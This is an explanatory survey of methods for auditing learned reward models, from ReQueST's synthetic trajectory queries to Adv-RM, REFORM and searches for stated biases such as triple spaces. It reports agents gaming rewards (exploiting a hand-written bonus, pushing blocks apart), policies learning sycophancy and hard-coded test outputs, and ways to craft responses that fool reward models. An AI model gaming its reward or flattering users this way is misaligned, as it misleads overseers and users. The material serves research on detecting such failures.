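The program starts from some trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the total $J+\lambda\log p$. The second term penalises trajectories that are unlikely under the generative model, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one candidate has $J=5$ and $\log p=-2$, and a less likely one has $J=9$ and $\log p=-12$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the totals are 4.8 and 7.8, so the program shows the person the less likely trajectory. With $\lambda=1$ the totals are 3 and −3, so it shows the more likely one.

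After each round of labels, the method retrains the reward model and restarts the search. Once the person is satisfied, an agent plans with the dynamics and reward models. It simulates many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few steps and plans again. A reward-maximising query therefore shows the person roughly what the agent would try to do before it acts.

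### Correcting an extrapolation

One test domain was a two-dimensional navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid a trap. The reward model learns from early labels that moving up and to the right, towards the goal, is good. It then extrapolates that moving further in that direction is also good, even past the goal, so an agent that planned with this model might overshoot.

Searching for the trajectory with the highest predicted reward finds the mistake, because that trajectory continues past the goal. The user labels the steps past the goal, and the retrained reward model no longer overrates them.

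Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on this navigation task, on handwritten digits and on Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees the track from above. They used three random seeds, and simulated users gave all the labels. On the navigation task, the reward model trained with ReQueST detected every unsafe state. Agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75 per cent of the time.

Much of this gap comes from the design of the task. The baselines took their queries from behaviour in the training environment, which the researchers built so that such behaviour would not reveal the trap. The result shows that synthetic queries can supply examples of a hazard that ordinary data lack, but it is weaker evidence about how often they would uncover an error in a task not designed to contain one. When the training and test environments were the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines,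 or did worse.

In ablations, tests that remove part of a method to see what it contributes, the value of each acquisition function depended on the domain. This is expected if each function exposes a different kind of error. Searching for the highest predicted reward, for example, helps only if the reward model overrates something that the generative model can produce. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of error to expect therefore has a reason to use all four functions, although some queries will be wasted on functions that turn out to be useless.

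### Realistic and informative queries

A low $\lambda$ lets the program build trajectories that would almost never occur. These can expose more errors, but a person may be unable to judge them. In Car Racing, some query images were incomprehensible. Reddy and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ varied by domain, so an auditor would have to tune it for each new task.

Experiments with simulated users understate how hard it is for a person to judge unrealistic behaviours. In a navigation task, a formula for the true reward can label any position, however odd the path that led there. In Car Racing, according to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user was itself a reward model, trained on many expert and random demonstrations. It would also label a meaningless image, but nobody could tell whether the label was right. Kazantzidis and colleagues decided against simulating the human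 because the game's true reward function can't be applied directly to frames that a learned model generates.

Realism matters less when nobody has to look at the trajectory. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), a language model sees two trajectories and writes a third that is meant to be better than both, which is then labelled as the preferred one in the training data. These imagined trajectories helped train the reward model even when they were physically impossible. However, the label assumes that the third trajectory is better, so the method adds training data but does not check the reward model against a judge.

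*PRIMT* (2025) stays closer to real motion. A language model edits a few steps of a trajectory, smooths the two or three steps on either side to avoid abrupt jumps, and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the original and edited versions are otherwise nearly identical, the training method attributes the difference in preference to the edited steps. Here too, models rather than people give the feedback.

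The penalty $\lambda\log p(\tau)$ keeps a query close to what is likely under the generative model, but that model can be wrong. If it has learned that apples sometimes vanish, it assigns a high probability to a scene with a vanishing apple, and no value of $\lambda$ will exclude that scene. Checking for such errors requires real behaviour. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), on robots that follow written instructions, pairs each imagined video with a record of the same actions carried out from the same starting state, so that researchers can compare the rewards predicted from the video with what happened.

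### Human judges in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ReQueST works with real people and more complex images. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off. In another, the distance between two blocks determined the reward sent to an ordinary learning agent, and touching either block counted as unsafe.

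Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to provide data for the dynamics model. Judging took much less time, about 10 hours for 700 clips. In the first round, one contractor watched 500 clips of imagined behaviour produced by random actions. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve, called a reward sketch, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to synthesise the other 200 clips, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest. They did not use uncertainty or novelty as criteria.

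The search was also simpler than in the original. It started from a recorded observation and adjusted only the actions, and the dynamics model predicted what followed. Queries therefore could not depart from the model's predictions, and there was no $\lambda$ to set.

In the arena with the open edge, the ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. Training it caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and all the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. The standard agent collected all three apples but, in the best case, fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. In the version with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself permanently high rewards, and only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

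This shows that people can usefully judge imagined behaviour, but not that choosing the behaviour actively made a difference, because no comparison agent had a reward model trained on the same number of random clips. When Rahtz and colleagues trained reward models on different fractions of the sketches, with random and optimised clips mixed together, the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches.

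A variant that used the original three labels instead of sketches did poorly, barely managing one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. The researchers also suspect that the search was harder. A small change to the actions barely alters the predicted reward unless it happens to bring the agent to an apple, so the optimiser has little to guide it. They could not test this because the reward models were so poor. If they are right, this kind of search would have just as much trouble finding a rare false positive surrounded by correctly scored behaviour.

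Image quality limited the verdicts as well. Apples appeared and vanished, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. The contractor had instructions to draw a curve at zero when the picture was too blurred to follow, and to treat a partly visible apple as absent. The reward model therefore received neutral scores for scenes the contractor had not understood. A "skip" button, which Kazantzidis and colleagues later provided, avoids such labels but wastes the query.

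The search missed one exploit. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would have stood next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then, within 15 steps, fell to 0.1 or below, as happens when an apple disappears. Agents found that they could collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-reward clips did not target this behaviour because it used only the learned reward. Such an audit has to maximise the whole reward that the policy will pursue, including any parts written by hand.

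In the same project, a reward model's error on held-out sketches was a relatively poor guide to how well the agent performed. Rahtz and colleagues blame inconsistent sketches and poor coverage, because clips made from random actions or chosen for extreme predicted rewards don't represent the states that a deployed agent visits. Their strongest signal of a reward model's quality came from a person steering through the learned simulator by hand while watching a graph of the predicted reward. The person was actively querying the model without a formula for choosing queries, but this was too slow for comparing large numbers of models.

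The approach also needs a judge who can recognise danger, preferably before it happens. A person can see an agent getting close to an edge, but gets no such warning before a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor lets go. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise. The judge would mislabel a query that showed such behaviour.

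### Having a person create the behaviour

Composing queries by optimisation is slow. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) reduced the extra work by taking preference queries from trajectories that their robots' learning algorithm generates anyway. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that planning these trajectories adds substantial work, and that the person still has to wait while the program alternates between generating trajectories and retraining.

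Their alternative, tested on Car Racing, lets a person drive inside the learned simulator. The user played ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, exploring freely and leaving the road on purpose, and the researchers cut the recordings into clips for labelling. To isolate the effect of this change, they compared their method with ReQueST using the same three labels and a real user.

ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise a 50-step clip. Its best model needed 75 clips, which took about 242 minutes to synthesise, compared with about 102 minutes of labelling. This contradicts the usual assumption that the judge's verdicts take the most time. The human-driven clips took five minutes to make and were more varied, scoring 25.64 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's clips.

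Agents trained on the human-driven clips scored higher on average, but the difference between the best models was not statistically significant over ten trials per method ($p=0.06$). The two methods did not differ in how often the car drove onto the grass.

In a map of the clips, the human-driven ones spread over most of the space, while ReQueST's formed tighter clusters but still covered a few regions that the driver had missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. Someone looking for subtle errors still has a reason to keep the optimiser, because it can find rare situations that a competent person wouldn't think to create. The researchers suggest training on human-driven clips first, then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST to cover what the driver left out, which would suit an auditor well.

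Human-driven clips can also contain unrealistic images. In a later experiment, two people compared 600 pairs of clips from the same simulator. Both skipped 172 of the pairs, more than a quarter, even though no optimiser had made the clips stranger. They skipped some because of hallucinated frames and others because the right answer was unclear. When both answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of the pairs that included unsafe driving and 23 per cent of the others.

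Both ways of creating behaviour depend on what the simulator has learned to depict. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of the road or the grass, their agents still drove competitively. When they changed both, performance dropped sharply, most likely because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. The simulator had learned from recordings with the original colours, so a driver or optimiser working inside it would probably not have encountered a red road.

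## Searching for single responses that a reward model misjudges

ReQueST improves a query by making many slight changes to a trajectory, but text doesn't allow such slight changes. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe". Replacing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Trying every response is impossible too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 responses of one token but $10^{50}$ of ten. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tried every one-token response and used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for longer ones. This algorithm uses the reward model's gradients to guess which token swaps will change the score in the desired direction, then tries them. Many of the high-scoring responses it found were ungrammatical, and emojis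 were common.

Such responses are of limited use to an auditor, because a judge has to be able to read a response to assess it, and its true quality has to be clear enough that the verdict isn't a matter of taste.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for unreadable responses. They trained a language model to write responses, used a fixed table to replace each token with another, and rewarded the language model according to the resulting nonsense's score. The scores came from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. With a random replacement table, the nonsense scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5, and all 800 test responses beat their references. Strings of random tokens scored −3.42 on average and none beat its reference, so a fixed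 test set of random strings would have made the reward model appear to handle nonsense well.

Gibberish is easy to recognise as a bad response, but a policy in ordinary training would seldom write it, because standard RLHF penalises drift from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. An auditor who wants to find errors that a policy might learn has to restrict the search to something like normal language.

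A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports attacks on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The optimiser treated each position in the text as a blend of many tokens and gradually forced it towards a single one. For one model, 100 optimised tokens raised the average reward from 0.237 to 0.954. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the reward fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The optimiser was meant to raise the reward, so this drop is better evidence of the optimiser's failure than of how many errors the model makes.

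In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited the rejected response in a preference pair until it outscored the chosen one. Their search scored 256 edited versions at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions of one response. They found that smaller search budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

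### Training a policy to find disagreements

Adv-RM (Bukharin et al., 2025) trains a language model to write the responses, which keeps its search close to natural language. It needs both the target reward model, whose errors the auditor wants to find, and a second reward model that scores the same responses for comparison.

An obvious approach would be to reward the attacking policy for responses on which the two models disagree most. But the policy might then find good responses that both models like, one of them slightly more than the other. Adv-RM therefore gives extra weight to a low score from the second model, and requires the target's score to exceed a threshold:

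$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's score, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt $x$. The constant $C$ is a large penalty for responses that the target doesn't overrate. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

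The weight $\lambda$ matters because two responses can have the same gap between the two models' scores and still differ greatly in quality. Suppose one response gets 3 from the target and 1 from the second model, while another gets 1 and −1. With $\lambda=1$, both give the attacking policy a reward of 2, even though both models give the first response a positive score. With $\lambda=10$, the first response gives a reward of −7 and the second gives 11.

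The table shows four kinds of response, with $\lambda=10$, $T=0$ and $C=25$.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacking policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models recognise it | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 |
| Bad, but the target overrates it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Bad, and neither model overrates it | −0.5 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| Bad, but both models overrate it | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 |

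Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that earned a high reward. The policy starts as an ordinary chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One search took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, roughly as long as normal policy training.

A filter then keeps a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If this difference were normally distributed across ordinary responses, about 2.5 per cent of them would meet the second condition.

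Adv-RM searches and filters using only the two models' scores, and a judge sees responses only at the end. This requires fewer verdicts, but the verdicts can't guide the search. If the judge finds that the first ten cases are harmless quirks, Adv-RM will keep producing similar ones.

### The test with a simulated judge

To measure success exactly, Bukharin and colleagues needed a known standard of preference, so they used a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold reward. They relabeled a set of preference pairs with it, then trained two smaller reward models on these labels, one to serve as the target and the other as the second opinion. The two models' training differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

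The comparison covered 128 prompts and used both of Bukharin and colleagues' tests of success. The looser test requires only a reversed ranking, while the strict one requires the target to overrate a clearly bad response.

| Search method | Success on the looser test | Success on the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Over-optimisation: training a policy on the target for too long | 7.59% | 1.34% |
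| TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv: rewriting in another style, such as biblical prose | 0% | 0% |

These rates are for prompts held out from the attacking policy's training. On the training prompts, Adv-RM passed the strict test 92.91 per cent of the time.

Over-optimisation is similar to what happens when a developer waits for reward hacking to appear. Here the policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Most of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A deliberate search found serious errors that this amount of ordinary training rarely exposed.

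The zero for synonym replacement is less informative because replacing words in a good answer rarely makes it bad enough to pass the strict test, even when it greatly distorts the target model's score. The search was also short, since TextFooler had at most 100 attempts per response, a tiny fraction of what Tamber and colleagues allowed, while Adv-RM used a policy trained over a full run. A longer search from responses that were already bad might have done better.

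Removing Adv-RM's filter reduced strict success on the training prompts from 92.91 to 73.27 per cent. Weighting the two reward models equally reduced it to 16.41 per cent, which fits the concern about good responses that both models score highly but by different amounts. Removing the threshold reduced it to zero, presumably because the policy could earn reward by writing text that the second model scored very low, whether or not the target model scored it highly.

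A success rate of 100 per cent means that, for every prompt tested, Adv-RM found at least one bad response that the target overrated. It doesn't mean that the target is usually wrong, because the researchers trained a policy to find errors, used it to generate four responses to each prompt, and kept only the one with the highest value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$.

### Results on public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that had performed well on the benchmark RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, they used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the second opinion. When they attacked that model, they used an in-house reward model instead.

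There was no known gold reward, so people and two language models served as judges, and only the looser test applied. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. The language models judged pairs of responses to 128 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-optimisation, human judges |
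|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Adv-RM beat over-optimisation by a wide margin on every model, according to every judge. The difference between 83 and 79 per cent means little with samples this small, but the human and machine verdicts on Nemotron 70B differ by much more than chance would explain. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models may also misjudge the adversarial responses and so underestimate the success rate. Here, the choice of judge changed the measured success rate from 24 to 83 per cent.

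Nemotron 70B had also supplied the gold reward in the simulation. Human judges confirmed most of the errors that Adv-RM found in it, including high scores for long responses with gibberish in the middle. The simulation therefore measured disagreement with a reward model that had such errors. This is legitimate because the simulation defined the gold reward as correct, but a response that counts as bad there need not be bad by human standards.

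The weaknesses differed between models. For example, Skywork 27B could give a high score to a response that only repeated the prompt, while Nemotron 340B overrated text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to or from Skywork 27B and not at all between the Nemotron models. An auditor therefore needs to run a new search for each reward model instead of using the errors found in one as a test set for the next.

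### When the search objective predicts quality

Adv-RM assumes that a high value of its objective, $R_1-\lambda R_2$, means a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the simulation by comparing the objective with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so the objective barely predicted their quality. It was −0.70 for responses written by the attacking policy, where the objective accounted for about half the variation in the gold reward. The target's own scores were similar in the two sets, so they don't explain the difference.

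This is consistent with Gleave and Irving's finding that ensemble disagreement was a poor guide to errors in existing pairs of summaries. If an auditor ranked a pool of ordinary responses by $R_1-\lambda R_2$ and sent the top few to a judge, the ranking would help very little. Large disagreements are informative, but they are rare on ordinary text, so the search has to produce responses that cause them.

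Part of the jump from −0.05 to −0.70 may be statistical. The attacking policy pushes the objective to extreme values, and a wider range of values tends to strengthen a correlation. Because the weight $\lambda$ is large, most of the variation in the objective comes from the second model, so the −0.70 mainly reflects how well that model recognises bad responses that the target overrates.

Some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward throughout RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that for ordinary responses this penalty would mostly add noise, so disagreement is better used to find extreme cases than to adjust every score.

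### Steering a response one token at a time

Adv-RM searches only for false positives. False negatives are harder to notice in normal use, because a policy trained on the reward model learns not to produce them.

Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* presents REFORM, a method that searches for both false negatives and false positives without a second reward model. It infers the quality of a response from the policy that wrote it. A policy trained to follow human preferences should write good responses, so a low score for one of them is probably a false negative. To find false positives, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same preference pairs with the labels flipped. This policy should write bad responses, so a high score for one of them suggests a false positive.

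To find a false negative, REFORM builds a response one token at a time:

1. The aligned policy lists its five most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of these tokens added.
3. The search favours tokens that give a low score and that the policy considers likely, adds one of them to the response, and repeats.

A well-behaved policy proposes a list of candidates for each token, and the reward model's scores guide the choice among them. A 200-token response requires about 1,000 scores but doesn't require training an attacking policy. The misaligned policy does require training, unless the auditor steers an existing model as it generates text.

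Ideally, the search would choose the token that gives the lowest average score across all the ways of finishing the response. Calculating that average would take too much computation, so REFORM uses the score of the unfinished response instead. Reward models learn from complete responses, so the researchers accept that this substitute is imperfect in theory, but they rely on earlier work that found it good enough in practice.

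The printed formula for false negatives appears to contain a mistake. It tells the search to choose the token $y_i$ that minimises

$$r(x,[y_{<i},y_i])+\alpha\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $\pi$ is the probability that the aligned policy gives to the token, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fluency. Suppose two tokens both lead to a score of 1.0, but one has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.05. The logarithms are about −0.5 and −3.0, so with $\alpha=1$ the totals are 0.5 and −2.0. Minimising picks the unlikely token, the opposite of what a fluency term is for. With a minus sign, the totals would be 1.5 and 4.0, and the search would pick the likely one.

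The published code matches the description. It reverses the sign of the reward, converts the result into probabilities, and adds the policy's probability for each token, so tokens that are likelier under the policy are more likely to be chosen. The plus sign is therefore probably an error in the paper and not in the experiments. The corresponding formula for false positives maximises its total, so the plus sign there is correct.

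### What REFORM found

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models they trained from Mistral 7B, using two datasets about harmful requests and 512 test examples from each. They counted a false negative when a new good response scored below the rejected response in the original pair, and a false positive when a new bad response scored above the chosen one. They also measured readability, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether each response was still as harmless or harmful as intended.

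Two simpler baselines used a language model to alter existing responses, one at random and the other with respect to a named attribute. Neither used the reward model to choose words. Both had difficulty finding false negatives, where REFORM did clearly better, but they did about as well as REFORM at finding false positives.

The success rate of a search also needs a baseline. On unaltered test pairs, the reward models ranked the chosen response higher only 63 per cent of the time for one dataset and 69 per cent for the other, so the existing responses already met the criterion for an error in roughly a third of the pairs. A search has to exceed that rate by a good margin to show that it has discovered much, although some of those pairs may have doubtful labels.

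REFORM might have found more false positives with a longer list of candidate tokens. Raising the length from five to ten or more improved coverage but made the responses less readable. The researchers kept it at five to keep meaningless text out of the training data they planned to build from these cases.

Even with five candidates, the text could be badly garbled. One prompt asked for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both responses in the dataset complied, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM produced a refusal that scored −1.21, which looks like a serious false negative if the judge cares about harmlessness. But the refusal was full of misspellings and random capital letters, so a judge who cares about clear writing might not call it good. Reading a single case like this one doesn't reveal whether the refusal, the spelling or both caused the low score.

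Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. Identifying the reasons requires a separate analysis of the collected responses.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't detect a bad response that both of its reward models overrate. In the earlier table of rewards, such a response gives the attacking policy a reward of −9, the same as a good response that both models score highly. Because the second model's score has a large weight, the policy even learns to avoid these responses. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

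Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs are likely to share the errors that come from the labels. Errors that come from chance factors, such as the order of the training data, are more likely to show up as disagreement between the models.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this limitation matters. Beigi, Jin and colleagues use a different search for exploitative responses and train a classifier to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. During policy training, they use the classifier's output to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. They compare this approach with several others, including retraining the reward model on Adv-RM's cases.

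The table gives their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate reflects how far a model gives up correct answers when the user disagrees. The code-gaming rate is the share of programming tasks on which the model cheats, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No training on a reward model | 34.1% | 3.8% |
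| Ordinary training on the reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty on drift | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained on Adv-RM's cases | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Beigi and colleagues' cases | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Beigi and colleagues' full method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The full method outperformed Adv-RM by 11.2 percentage points on sycophancy and 18.0 points on code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to training data shared by Adv-RM's two reward models. They believe this gives both models the same biases towards these ordinary-looking exploits, so disagreement between the models can't expose the problem.

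The researchers inferred this explanation from how policies behaved after training. A direct test would compare the two reward models' scores on sycophantic answers and on code that cheats. Much of the gap also seems to have another cause. When Beigi and colleagues used their own cases only to retrain the reward model, as Adv-RM does, the advantage shrank to 4.5 points on sycophancy and 4.1 on code gaming. The remaining 6.7 and 13.9 points came from having a classifier screen responses throughout training, so only the 4.5- and 4.1-point differences are evidence about which search found more useful errors.

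Adv-RM's cases were associated with rates of these exploits about 20 points lower than with ordinary training, although a stronger penalty on drift achieved more than half of that reduction.

Work on ensembles provides independent evidence that evaluators can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models made reward hacking less severe, especially when the models were pretrained separately, but a policy could still exploit errors they all shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the combined verdicts of several evaluators as the reward. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The model had learned faulty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed. A search for disagreement among those evaluators would probably have missed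 these patterns.

Shared errors can also distort the measured success of a search. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that researchers seldom observe the true quality of a response and often use the score from one stronger judge instead. If this judge is a language model with the same bias as the target, it will also give high scores to the responses that the target overrates, and the search will appear to have found nothing.

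An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a second reward model with a different base model and different preference data. Bukharin and colleagues' results fit this advice. When Adv-RM compared Skywork 27B with a model from another family, human judges confirmed every sampled error in Skywork 27B. When it compared Nemotron 340B with another Nemotron model, they confirmed only 79 per cent of the sampled errors in Nemotron 340B. Each case involved only one pair of models, so the difference could have other causes, such as the strength of the target.

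REFORM doesn't need a second reward model, but the aligned policy that writes the responses can share the reward model's errors. That policy either learns from the same preference data as the reward model or is steered by the reward model itself. If annotators favoured flattery, the policy will flatter too, and REFORM will treat the flattering answers as good ones.

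## Searching for biases that can be stated in words

Adv-RM and REFORM find individual responses that the reward model misjudges. A general description of a bias, such as "prefers responses with a named but unsourced quotation", is more useful because an auditor can test whether adding such a quotation raises the scores of answers to new prompts, and a developer can write training examples that counteract the bias.

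A general statement, unlike a single misjudged response, can also be wrong about when a bias appears or what causes it. The reward model may reward such quotations only in answers about politics, or it may be rewarding the extra length instead. An auditor therefore needs a batch of test cases for each statement, and a way to choose which of the countless possible statements to test. Wang and colleagues had a language model propose the statements, and used the results of each round of tests to decide which ones to refine.

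### Two measures of a bias

To test an attribute $A$, a language model creates counterfactual pairs by adding the attribute to ordinary responses. If $y$ is the original response and $y_A$ the rewritten one, the two measures are

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_A)-r(x,y)\big],\qquad J(A)=\Pr\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_A \text{ to } y\big]$$

$R(A)$, the bias strength, is the average number of points that the attribute adds to the reward model's score. $J(A)$ is the win rate of the rewritten responses according to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A win rate of 0.5 means the judge is indifferent.

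Suppose the attribute is an unsourced quotation, and the auditor adds one to each of four answers. The reward model's scores change by +1.5, +0.2, −0.3 and +1.0, so the average change $R(A)$ is 0.6. The judge prefers the version with the quotation in one of the four comparisons, so $J(A)$ is 0.25. The search is for attributes like this one, which raise the reward model's score on average but usually make the answer worse according to the judge. A high $R(A)$ alone could be appropriate, since correcting an error in an answer should also raise its score.

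The rewriting model has instructions to change as little as possible and to leave existing mistakes alone. One prompt was about how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original response was a one-sentence refusal. To add the attribute "describes common mistakes or oversights that lead to discovery of the activity", the rewriting model kept the refusal and added that nervous behaviour and mismatched identification tend to get people caught.

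Wang and colleagues also considered a definition that doesn't require rewriting responses. It compares the average score of natural responses that have the attribute with the average score of those that lack it. They rejected this definition because some attributes are too rare to sample. For example, none of the sampled responses on political topics had triple spaces between words, so an average score for responses with that attribute could not be computed.

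Wang and colleagues point out that the same procedure can compare any two evaluators, even if neither is clearly better. The search looks only for attributes that the reward model overrates. To find good attributes that it underrates, an auditor would have to reverse both criteria.

### How the search works

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, with these steps:

1. The researchers describe the topic in a line, such as "User asks for medical advice for common health issues", and generate synthetic prompts for it. Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
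2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that the reward model may be rewarding. The search starts with 64 proposals.
3. A language model adds each attribute to answers to 16 prompts, or 32 in later rounds, and the reward model scores the results. The program drops up to 40 per cent of the attributes, starting with the lowest $R(A)$.
4. The judge compares the original and rewritten answers for the remaining attributes. The program drops up to 30 per cent of these, starting with the highest $J(A)$.
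5. The program keeps the 16 attributes that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$.
6. A language model receives each survivor, its history and the rest of the population, and writes four variations on it. The program merges near-duplicates and returns old and new attributes to step 3 with a fresh sample of prompts.
7. After five rounds, the program keeps 10 finalists. The researchers filter them and test the remaining candidates on new data.

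The prompt in step 2 reverses the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so answers that scored 5, 3 and 1 appear with scores of 0, 2 and 4. The language model then has to identify features that are more common in the low-scoring answers, which are actually the ones the reward model scored highest. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores to steer the language model towards undesirable attributes, because it might simply list these answers' virtues if it were shown their real scores.

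The order of steps 3 and 4 saves money. Calls to the judge were the main cost, so the program first uses the cheaper reward model to remove attributes that don't raise the score.

Step 5 uses the Pareto frontier, the set of attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures. The table shows four invented attributes.

| Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.45 | Yes |
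| Q | 1.2 | 0.20 | Yes |
| S | 0.9 | 0.30 | No, because Q is better on both measures |
| T | 0.4 | 0.03 | Yes |

If there is room for three attributes, the program keeps P, Q and T. It would add S only after taking everything on the frontier. This lets the search keep a strong bias that the judge only slightly disfavours alongside a weak one that it strongly disfavours, without setting how many reward points a lower win rate is worth. If there is room for only two, the program keeps P and Q because it breaks ties in favour of the higher $R(A)$, so small biases are dropped first when the frontier has more attributes than the program can keep.

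### The triple-space bias

The preference for triple spaces resembles attribute T. In the batch described earlier, it had an $R(A)$ of 0.41 and a $J(A)$ of 0.03. The sampled answers contained no triple spaces, so the language model could not have derived the attribute from a high-scoring answer. The attribute emerged from mutation over four generations.

The effect was larger in the final test, where three language models did the rewriting. Their versions raised the score by 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 on average, and the judge preferred each model's versions only 2 per cent of the time. A batch of a few dozen prompts gives only a rough estimate of a bias, so the search can easily discard a real one or keep a false one.

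Wang and colleagues then tripled the spaces in answers on all 20 topics. The average effect was +2.37 when users wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory and +2.31 when they asked whether the model was conscious. It was close to zero for how-to guides, −2.20 for Python questions and −3.68 for workplace emails. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.37 gives the triple-spaced answer a 91 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of −3.68 gives it about 2 per cent.

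The unweighted average over the 20 topics is only 0.07, so a test on an even mix of them would have hidden the bias. Searching topic by topic avoided this but could still miss a bias that depends on something else, such as conversation length or the user's language.

### What the search found

The February 2026 version of the paper lists 17 candidate biases in the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 7 of the 20 topics. On new data, 10 of the 17 passed significance tests on both measures. The table shows two that passed and three that failed, with a separate result for each rewriting model.

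| Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a named official or agency as evidence, with no citation | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Confirmed |
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Confirmed |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Failed: the judge is indifferent |
| Includes a sentence on what would change the model's view | +3.08, +1.99, +1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | Failed: the judge's verdicts are mixed |
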